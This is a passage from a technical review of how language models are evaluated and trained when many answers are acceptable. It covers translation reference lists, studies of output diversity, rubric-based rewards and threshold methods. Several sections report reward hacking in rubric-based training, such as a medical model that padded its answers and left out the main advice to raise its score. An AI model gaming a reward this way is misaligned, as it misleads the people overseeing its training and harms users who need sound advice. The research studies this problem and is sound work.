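The winning system beat the five human answers only in Japanese and Korean, where the lists of acceptable translations are longest and five answers cover only a small part of each.

Khayrallah and colleagues found that their best Hungarian and Korean systems for producing many acceptable translations scored more than 20 BLEU points below the systems with the best single translations. They suspect that training on varied answers improves the long list but makes the top answer worse.

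Some of the systems' apparent mistakes were correct translations missing from Duolingo's lists. Vietnamese has several words for "she", depending on the woman's age relative to the speaker. The list for "she has bread" left out the one for an older woman, so translations that used it were counted as wrong. An incomplete list can still provide examples for learning which answers are acceptable, but that is a different problem from looking answers up.

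### From lists of wordings to tests of meaning

Recent work gives more reasons not to treat human references as the standard. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines an annual translation competition in which experts mark errors in both the human references and the machine output. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Across the three years, 19% to 87% of reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the languages. Kim and colleagues also deliberately put errors into references. None of the scores they tested reliably detected a changed name, such as Pablo Picasso in place of Vicente Siso, and such changes reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems.

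In longer texts, whether a phrase is acceptable can also depend on where it appears. Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, studied technical terms in scientific papers translated between English and French. An author may write "automatic translation system" once and "translation system" after that. Writers create such variants as they go, so Dahan and colleagues conclude that nobody can list them all in advance, even with a bigger glossary. The machine systems already varied their terms less than human translators did. Instructing them to follow a glossary improved their accuracy and consistency scores but suppressed valid variation.

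One alternative is to test the meaning directly. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write multiple-choice questions about a reference translation, then counted how many it could answer from the new translation alone. Differences in wording affected this score far less than they affected BLEU, which typically varied by 7.7 points among translations with the same meaning. But the questions can miss a serious error. When a sentence used nearly the same words as the reference but had a different meaning, the model could still answer 56% of the questions in English, because most of the details hadn't changed.

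### Why a story can't be listed

Listing every acceptable translation works best for a short sentence with a fixed meaning, such as "is my explanation clear?", where a translator can consider each choice more or less separately. Even then the lists have gaps, but they are good enough to mark most learners' answers.

Literary translation is harder because translators may reasonably disagree about what to preserve. Wu, Wieting and Smith (2024), in *Learning from Many Voices*, compare three published English versions of a paragraph from *The Phantom of the Opera*. One uses "dumb-show" for the French *mimique*, which brings out the word's connection with the theatre. All three versions may be acceptable, but they aren't interchangeable. More variety wasn't always useful. Wu and colleagues trained one model on paragraphs whose human translations were close in meaning and another on paragraphs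 whose translations were far apart. Professional translators preferred the first model's output 76% of the time and the second's 11%, with the rest ties. Some of the widely differing translations may have been mismatched or unfaithful.

Unlike a translation, a new story has no source text. One good story about a lighthouse keeper might have him drown on the second page and another might have him retire to Spain, so the two have no matching phrases to swap. Changing an event may also spoil everything after it. Annotators could collect a thousand good stories, but a new story's distance from the nearest one would be a poor measure of its quality, since an excellent story might share no more wording with its nearest match than a terrible one does.

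People can still judge a long text without a list of acceptable answers. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers read human and AI translations of book excerpts of about 8,000 words. They were asked whether each was acceptable as a published translation and, separately, which one they preferred. They preferred the human translations overall, but a translation can be good enough to publish even if readers prefer another.

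## Open-ended requests: how people rate many answers and how varied models are

An acceptable-set target is worth using only if people often ask for things that have many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues estimated how often they do, using 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another model, GPT-4o, classified 26,070 of the requests (about 70%) as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid answer. The sample excludes requests over 200 characters, which include most requests to correct a pasted document, so the open-ended share of all requests could be lower.

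The open-ended requests make up a dataset called Infinity-Chat. GPT-4o sorted them into six broad types and 17 narrower ones, and a request could have several labels. Creative writing was the most common, at 58%. Others included explanations of a concept (24%), help with learning a skill (23%), hypothetical questions (22%) and requests for ideas (15%). Many of these requests can also be answered wrongly. For example, there are many good explanations of inflation but also many false ones, which the acceptable set has to exclude.

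### How people rate many answers to one request

Jiang and colleagues studied how people judge different answers to the same request. They chose 50 requests and had 25 people rate each of 15 responses per request from 1 to 5. 25 people also compared each of 10 pairs of responses per request, which brought the total to 31,250 judgements. Earlier datasets often had about three people per item, which is too few to show how opinions are divided.

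The raters often disagreed about which of two responses was better, and on some pairs they split almost evenly across all the options. The average ratings of different responses were also often close. This supports the premise that many requests have several answers that are about equally good.

However, very different sets of ratings can have nearly the same average. Suppose all 25 people rate one bakery name 3, while 13 people rate another name 5 and 12 rate it 1. The averages are 3.00 and 3.08, so a boundary based on the average treats the names almost alike. But if a name is acceptable only when the person who asked would rate it at least 4, the second name is acceptable to 13 people and the first to nobody. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the general question of what a pooled score measures in preference data when several responses are acceptable.

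Raters can also disagree without differing in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a rating may express a stable preference, a weak one that depends on the context, or none at all. Asking the same people again would help distinguish these cases. If the 12 people who disliked the second name gave it a 4 a week later, there would be little reason to build a separate acceptable set for them.

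### What this means for a boundary set by a score

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, ratings from four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each response. All three kinds of score tracked the human ratings less well when the responses were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

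Some of this drop would happen with any imperfect score. A bathroom scale accurate to within a kilogram can rank most adults by weight, but it can't rank people who all weigh about 70 kilograms. The human averages are uncertain too. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2, so differences between responses smaller than that may be due to chance.

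Reward models give clearly different scores to responses that people like equally well. Whatever the reason for this mismatch, a model trained to maximize the score will favour the responses that the reward model overrates.

A threshold on the score avoids some of this trouble, depending on where it is set. Suppose people find ten bakery names equally good, but a reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and so on up to 2.8. A threshold of 1.9 rejects five of them, although people like those five as much as the rest. A threshold of 0.8 keeps all ten, but it may also admit some bad names that the reward model overrates. The best place for the threshold is in a gap between the scores of clearly bad responses and decent ones, if one exists. Reward models are more reliable at separating those two groups than at ranking good responses, which a maximizer needs them to do.

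More recent reward models still have trouble with varied tastes. *RMGAP* (2026) tested how well they handle different preferences, and the most accurate model identified the preferred response in a pair 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Its rankings also changed when the request was paraphrased, with a consistency score of only 58%. If a trainer used such a model to decide which answers are acceptable, it might accept a name when the baker writes "Suggest a name for my bakery" and reject the same name when the baker writes "What should I call my bakery?"

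### How alike models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much of the range of possible answers is covered by models' responses. They gave 100 of the open-ended requests to 25 models available by early 2025 and collected 50 responses per request from each model, or 125,000 in total. To compare two responses, they used another model to convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

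When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. For comparison, responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe some phone cases. In the best-known example, 1,250 responses to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

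In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results. They asked each of 15 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 50 metaphors about time. Another model read the 750 responses and noted what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with rarer comparisons such as a glacier or a calligrapher. In 2,150 responses from the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The responses had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, and the second cluster was mostly an artefact of how the original chart flattened the data.

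The tail of rare metaphors matters for an acceptable-set target because filtering and quantilizing can make a rare metaphor more common but can't add a missing one. This tail was smaller than it looks, though, because much of it came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of different metaphors was only 1.86. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

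Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to using a similarity of 0.8 as a sign that responses had converged. A response that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief express different ideas, but they share a subject, a length and a style. The researchers found that such pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them are above 0.8, depending on how one decides which ideas are different. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share, so some of the convergence is real, though much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested. It persisted in the newer models, where repeated answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

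### Comparing models with people

People also often compare time to a river, so these results don't show that models are less varied than people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' answers to 390 other open-ended requests, written in 13 languages and each answered by at least three people. Two answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for two answers from different models and 0.857 for two from the same model. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but the gap hardly changed when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and repeated the same-model comparison with two other measures.

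Comparing one model with several people is a little unfair, since one person who answered the same question 50 times would probably repeat themselves too. In the fairer comparison, between different models and different people, the models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque. The 23 models were all open-weight, and none was among the leading models of 2026.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, included newer models and avoided embeddings by asking for single words. He gave 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers to that request, while 31% of American students in an older survey named oak first. Across the 20 categories that both studies covered, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. Models' answers were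 still less varied when Parikh gave each model one vote. In 14 of the categories, the effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The students were sometimes less varied than the models. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. A sampling rule based on the students' answers would preserve people's habits, as Duolingo's weights do.

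Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Parikh found that newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more common answers than their predecessors, while several recent Claude models gave less common ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared full responses on three representative measures and found that, between 2024 and 2026, responses from the same model became more similar while responses from different models became less similar. That finding suggests that someone who wants variety now has more reason to consult several models rather than ask the same one again.

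Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, proposed a direct measure of how much of the range of human answers a model reaches. They split human answers into two equal groups and calculated the share of the first group that had a close match in the second. To measure the model, they then replaced the second group with the same number of model answers. In one example, people suggest using a rope to "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model that suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash has reached three of the four human answers, and two of its own three answers are within the human range.

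Yang and colleagues tested five open models from 2024 and early 2025 on three tasks. On each task, the second group of people covered about 89% of the first group's answers, while the models covered 50% to 55% on average. Between 92% and 97% of the models' answers were within the human range, but they clustered around the most typical ones. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words, reduced the models' coverage from 50% to 21% on the task about uses for objects.

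The human range differs from the acceptable set, though. In Harry Potter fan fiction, the passages that the models missed were more likely to include characters from outside the books, and their prose was more fragmentary. Some of these passages are probably inventive and others just badly written, but the measure counts both as gaps.

### Counting the different answers: NoveltyBench

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different answers a user can expect, which average similarity doesn't show. The researchers wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 requests and took the rest from WildChat. They sampled ten responses to each request and sorted them into equivalence classes. Two responses belong to different classes only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories that differ only in their characters' names, for example, belong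 to the same class.

The team labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix. The classifier compares each new response with a randomly chosen member of each existing class. If the response matches one, it joins that class, and otherwise it starts a new one. The distinct count is the final number of classes. It can depend on the order of the responses, because the classifier may match A with B and B with C without matching A with C.

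The distinct count ignores quality, so Zhang and colleagues added a second measure, utility. They imagined a user who reads the responses one at a time and, after each one, asks for another with probability p, which they call patience and set at 0.8. For k responses, the formula is

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ,

where the sum runs over responses i = 1 to k. The quality score uᵢ runs from 1 to 10 and comes from a reward model. The term nᵢ is 1 if response i starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1, so ten different responses of quality 10 would have a utility of 10.

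Suppose the bakery model gives four names, in the order below.

| Response | Quality | New class? | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Loaf | 8 | yes | 0.339 | 2.71 |
| The Golden Loaf | 8 | no | 0.271 | 0 |
| Morning Crumb | 7 | yes | 0.217 | 1.52 |
| Rye and Shine | 6 | yes | 0.173 | 1.04 |

The distinct count is 3 and the utility is 5.27. If the repeated name came last instead of second, the utility would be 5.91, because the user would be more likely to see the other two names. A model that gave "Golden Loaf" four times would score 2.71, even though each answer was good.

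Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some of the results, for ten responses, were as follows.

| Model | Distinct count | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest model was the most varied, but its low utility shows that many of its answers were poor. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family, though more able models are not always less varied. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found only a weak correlation (−0.32) between NoveltyBench results and scores on a difficult knowledge test. That correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation between models.

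Utility rewards both quality and variety, but it sets no minimum quality for an answer to count. A new answer of quality 1 still adds a little to the total, so a model can raise its utility by replacing a repeated good answer with a bad new one. The quality scores also come from a reward model, which may give different scores to answers that people like equally well.

### Counting only the answers that pass

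Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, drew a boundary between valid and invalid answers. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid responses divided by the number of attempts. They tested it mainly on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described some input data and let the model write any function that processed it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all those inputs, even if their code differed. These checks don't require a language model to judge the answers, but the standard for validity is low, since a function that always returns 1 would pass.

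By this measure, preference-tuned models did better than models trained only to imitate example answers, because preference tuning greatly increased the number of valid programs. But when Shypula and colleagues looked at the valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more.

Suppose an imitation-trained model writes 8 valid programs in 32 attempts, and two of them do the same thing. It has 7 different valid programs, for a score of 7/32, or 0.22. A preference-tuned model writes 24 valid programs, also in 32 attempts. Thirteen of them do the same thing and the other 11 each do something different, which makes 12 different valid programs. Its score is 12/32, or 0.38, so it looks more varied than the first model.

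Shypula and colleagues also measured variety among only the valid programs, by comparing them in pairs. Dividing the number of different programs by the number of valid ones would be misleading, because repeats become more likely as the number of programs grows. The first model's 8 valid programs form 28 pairs, and the two programs do different things in 27 of them (96%). The second model's 24 valid programs form 276 pairs, and the two programs differ in 198 of them (72%), so the second model is less varied by this measure.

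The first measure depends on both Z, the total probability of acceptable responses, and the shares q of the individual responses, while the second depends only on the shares. Someone who pays for each attempt, for example to generate training data, may care more about the first. A trainer who wants to know whether a change in training has narrowed the model's choice among good answers needs the second. The proportion of lost variety that comes from this narrowing can vary even between similar tasks. Karouzos and colleagues found that it was 38% on a second programming benchmark, compared with under 10% on the first.

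Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern in stories written for 100 creative prompts, with another language model judging quality and similarity. The preference-tuned models wrote better stories that were more alike, and they scored higher when the score took quality into account. The models in these comparisons were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models already give nearly all valid answers, so they have less to gain from a higher Z, and any further loss of variety would be harder to offset.

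### Asking for variety

Some training methods directly make a model's answers more varied, for instance by favouring unusual acceptable responses, but changing the prompt takes much less work. Zhang and colleagues found that telling a model to produce unique answers helped only slightly. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better, and made three leading models of the time about as varied as eight human writers. This helps a novelist who keeps asking for more names, but people who ask only once still get the usual first answer.

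Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with rewording, at least by some measures. They tried five alternative prompts on twelve metaphor topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and they did not check whether the metaphors were still good.

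Models can also converge on a few answers when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, compared with 4 when he asked for any fruit. But durian made up 44% of the unusual-fruit answers, and the top three fruits made up 84%.

The leading models of late 2026 are very good at giving unusual answers when asked to. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe an alien creature and counted how many of ten features, such as how it moves or senses things, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. When simply asked for an alien creature, GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.3, both higher than a sample of 100 people. When asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, the two models averaged 9.6 and 9.8. Longer descriptions have more chances to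 score, which may help the models. The test also measures how strange each creature is, not how much the creatures vary, so thirty copies of one creature would score as well as thirty different, equally strange ones.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared how varied teaching materials are when written by models and by people. Prompting GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for diversity made their materials 28% less similar to one another on average, but they were still 27% more similar than those written by people. The models used a wider vocabulary, but the mix of praise, questions and other kinds of comment stayed much the same.

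## Rubrics and minimum thresholds as the test of acceptability

A rubric can define which responses are acceptable by breaking "good enough" into separate yes/no criteria, such as "The poem is about rain." It is an alternative to listing every good poem about rain, which nobody can do, and to using reward models, which are unreliable at ranking good responses against one another. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria each response meets. The trainer then needs a rule for combining the judge's answers, and not every rule produces an acceptable set.

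### Adding up the criteria or requiring them

Suppose a teacher wants a four-line poem about rain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With those weights, the teacher's rubric might be:

- The poem is about rain (essential, 1.0).
- It has four lines (essential, 1.0).
- It contains a vivid image (important, 0.7).
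- It rhymes (optional, 0.3).
- It has a title (optional, 0.3).

One rule is a weighted sum, which adds up the weights of the criteria a poem meets and divides by the total weight, 3.3. Another is to accept any poem that meets both essential criteria.

| Four-line poem | Weighted sum | Meets both essential criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| About rain, with an image, rhyme and title | 1.00 | yes |
| About rain, with an image only | 0.82 | yes |
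| About snow, with an image, rhyme and title | 0.70 | no |
| About rain, with no extras | 0.61 | yes |

Under the second rule, the three rain poems form an acceptable set, and none counts as better than the others. With the weighted sum, the trainer again has a score to maximize. Only poems with an image, a rhyme and a title get full marks, so training favours those, even though the teacher called rhymes and titles optional.

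The snow poem also has a higher total than the plain rain poem, because its extras make up for having the wrong subject. No cut-off could therefore accept the plain rain poem and reject the snow poem. To make such a cut-off possible, each essential criterion would have to weigh more than 1.3, the combined weight of the other three kinds of credit.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes plain sums for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist and ignoring how the criteria depend on each other. For example, the snow poem earns 0.7 for its image, although this teacher can't use an image of snow. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that even equally weighted criteria can affect the total unequally, because the judge's scores for success and failure differ more on some criteria than on others.

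Some recent methods combine the two rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images. A response gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, and otherwise it gets a weighted sum. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for web applications. An application that fails the basic checks earns at most 0.1, and one that passes earns more than 0.2, with the exact amount depending on how well it meets the remaining requirements. Rules like these would exclude the snow poem but still favour rain poems with rhymes and titles, whereas a satisficing reward would be the same for all three rain poems.

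### What the rules do in training

Much of this research starts from Gunjal and colleagues' work. They had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, guided by reference answers. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the reward was the weighted sum of the criterion scores. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10.

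The single score worked best overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, training on it gave results up to 31% higher than training on 1-to-10 scores given without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and this test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have done well on the test.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on a weighted sum can make a model's answers much worse. The study measured medical answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to get emergency care. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from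 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

A test on the untrained model's answers helps explain why. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain reward by leaving out the main advice and naming one more relevant item.

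The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria counted.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria, each counting only if the answer meets all of them | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but the groups didn't need to be all-or-nothing. The overall score did at least as well, as did a version with rewritten groups and partial credit for each, which reached 36.3. The benefit seems to come from judging related criteria together rather than from requiring that all of them be met.

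The harm also depends on the subject. In writing tasks, the plain weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared ways of combining criteria to grade existing responses and found that the choice made little difference. But training can change a model's responses to suit the rule, so a flaw that rarely matters in grading can matter much more in training.

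Requiring a response to meet every criterion also has a practical drawback. These experiments used GRPO, a training method in which the model writes several responses to the same request and training reinforces those that score above their average. If all the responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This happened in about two thirds of cases when the researchers merged a whole rubric into one pass/fail group.

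If a model meets each of five criteria half the time, independently, it meets all five once in 32 attempts on average. A group of eight responses then has a 78% chance of containing no success. A trainer could still reward progress in such a group by giving partial credit to responses outside the acceptable set, while giving every response inside it the same full reward. The model could then improve on hard requests without being trained to favor one acceptable response over another.

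### How judging errors add up

Requiring every criterion also makes the judge's errors more costly. Suppose the teacher makes all five poem criteria essential, and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A poem that meets all five then passes with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so the judge rejects almost a quarter of the acceptable poems. With 20 criteria, it would reject 64% of them.

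The opposite mistake is rarer. A poem with one fault gets through only if the judge misses that fault and correctly passes the poem on the other four criteria, which happens about 4% of the time. But if only a tenth of the poems are acceptable and the rest have one fault each, nearly a third of those that pass will be faulty.

Real errors may not be independent. A judge that completely misreads a poem will probably get several criteria wrong, which concentrates the errors on fewer poems. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the share of acceptable poems that pass could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

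If the errors are random, taking a majority vote of three independent judgements on each criterion would raise the share of acceptable poems that pass to 96%. But a judge that doesn't recognize half-rhymes will keep rejecting the same poems, and the acceptable set will lose its less conventional poems. Requiring only four of the five criteria would let through 98% of the acceptable poems, but also 82% of poems with one real fault.

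Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges agreed with a panel of three leading models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On medical criteria, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority 92.1% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, agreed 82.9%. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly failed a response in 3.2% of its decisions, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 6.8%. If the responses truly met half of the criteria and errors were independent, an answer that met five criteria would pass all five about 72% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B and 48% with GPT-4o-mini.

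Training can make these errors more common because it reinforces responses that benefit from them. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that a model had just started to pass. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, the share of these new passes that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

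In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion had two parts and the response met only one. Splitting such a criterion in two should make this mistake less likely, but it adds another judgement that has to be right before a good response can pass.

### What a rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge would accept a nonsensical poem that met all five of the teacher's criteria, because none of them requires the poem to make sense. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar problem even with the stronger judge. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model did better on completeness and on criteria that an answer meets by mentioning something, but its answers became less accurate, concise and relevant.

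Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to the weighted sum. The grouping experiment shows that the sum accounts for only part of the damage. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, so that no criterion could make up for another, appropriateness was still only 36.9, compared with 54.1 before training.

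Missing criteria could explain some of the rest, since the original rubrics didn't forbid burying the main advice under unrequested material. But adding a clause to each group to rule out such failures gained only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The judge's errors may also have contributed.

Gaps like these are less dangerous if the rubric only filters the reference model's responses, because filtering limits how much more common a nonsense poem can become. Training the model to score well on the rubric has no such limit unless the trainer adds one, so a nonsense poem that gets full marks can become the model's usual answer.

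### Rubrics in creative writing

A weighted sum also hides which criteria a model keeps failing. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these failures to help a model find responses it would rarely produce by itself. The model first writes eight responses. The method then picks up to five heavily weighted criteria that many of the responses failed, adds them to the request as hints, and has the model write eight more.

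The method keeps the new responses that score above the original group's average on the full rubric, then trains the model to produce them without the hints. The training concentrates on words the model would have been unlikely to use otherwise. After an early phase (80 steps in the writing experiments), the hints stop and ordinary rubric training continues.

The table shows scores on CreativeWriting-V3, a test in which a language model grades stories and other pieces against a rubric.

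| Model | Untrained | Plain rubric training | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.28 | 43.30 | 46.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.94 | 64.93 | 70.96 |

Plain rubric training did not improve the larger model's score on this test, while RISE-RL raised it by 6 points. On WritingBench, which covers more practical kinds of writing, the larger model scored 76.89 with plain training and 77.37 with RISE-RL. Extra computing time doesn't explain the smaller model's gain in creative writing. When Hou and colleagues gave plain training about as much time as RISE-RL, the smaller model scored 44.57.

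The experiments also measured variety. Each version of the smaller model wrote six responses to each of 32 prompts, and another language model compared the sets in pairs, scoring the margin between them from −3 to 3. RISE-RL's variety score was 5.8% higher than the untrained model's.

That difference is small. If the untrained model scored near the middle of the scale, it corresponds to an average margin of less than 0.2, where 1 means "slightly more diverse". The judge also looked for differences in wording, structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery, and was instructed not to expect different plots. Six versions of the same story in different styles could therefore score well.

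Even a small gain is notable, since training often makes a model's writing less varied. RISE-RL still trains towards a weighted sum, and its hints steer the model towards the criteria it has been failing. It doesn't reward variety, so any increase is a side effect of making the model try more approaches early in training.

### When every response passes

As a model improves, more of its responses meet the easier criteria. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion saturated when every response in the current group gets full marks on it. GRPO compares each response with the group's average, so a saturated criterion adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the update.

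RARE replaces up to three saturated criteria at a time and keeps the rest. GPT-5.4 reads the eight responses, looks for differences in quality that the remaining criteria miss, and writes new criteria about them. The judge then rescores the same eight responses before the update. In the most successful version, each new criterion described a flaw GPT-5.4 had noticed, and a response got full marks for avoiding it.

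In one example, all eight video scripts included everything the user had requested, so the criterion for coverage could not distinguish between them. The replacement criterion was whether the events made causal sense. One script lost all its marks because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write scripts for three types of video and tested it on 596 requests. The untrained model scored 63.66 out of 100. Training with a fixed rubric for each request raised the score to 71.98, and training with RARE raised it to 75.80. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the scripts, but human raters also favored RARE. In 60 blind comparisons, a majority of raters preferred RARE's script in 38 and the fixed rubric's script in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine.

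A trainer who wants to maximize quality can no longer use a saturated criterion to rank responses, but a satisficer counts the saturation as a success because the responses now meet that part of the standard. If all the essential criteria are saturated and the rubric is complete, the satisficer has no reason to make it stricter. Doing so would resemble the rising aspiration level in Simon's theory.

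But the ghost script probably wasn't acceptable in the first place, because its events made no sense, so the new criterion corrected an incomplete rubric. A later criterion might instead reject scripts that the user would have accepted. Both changes make the scores differ again, so the trainer can't tell from the scores which has happened. The trainer could find out by showing people some of the responses that pass the old rubric and asking whether they would accept them.

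A criterion can also be saturated in a small group even though the model sometimes fails it. If the model meets a criterion 90% of the time, all eight responses in a group will meet it 43% of the time. A satisficer therefore has a good reason to keep saturated criteria as requirements. Checking them takes only the judge's time, and they start to affect training again if the model slips. Tian and colleagues found that after RARE replaced old requirements, later scripts still mostly met them, but an essential criterion may need to be met more reliably than that.

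The new criteria can become saturated too. Tian and colleagues followed 846 criteria that had shown room for improvement and reappeared later in training. By then, all eight responses received full marks on 24.5% of them. A trainer could keep replacing saturated criteria indefinitely, but a satisficer needs to decide when to stop. Stopping does not make the responses varied, because a pass/fail reward doesn't favour variety.

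### Minimum scores: SITAlign

Boundaries can also come from minimum scores on several qualities. SITAlign, which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduced, applies Simon's idea to responses as a model writes them, without retraining the model. It maximizes one quality, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. In a simplified form with one threshold b, the problem is to maximize

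expected helpfulness − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

subject to

expected harmlessness ≥ b.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce a dual variable λ, which acts as a price on harmlessness. The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by

exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model would meet the threshold anyway, λ is zero and harmlessness has no influence. Otherwise, λ is just large enough for the model to meet it. This is a weighted sum again, but the threshold determines the weight, so nobody has to decide in advance how much helpfulness a unit of harmlessness is worth.

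Solving this exactly while a model is writing would take too long, so SITAlign works one token at a time. It considers ten possible next tokens, estimates the final scores each would lead to, and approximates λ.

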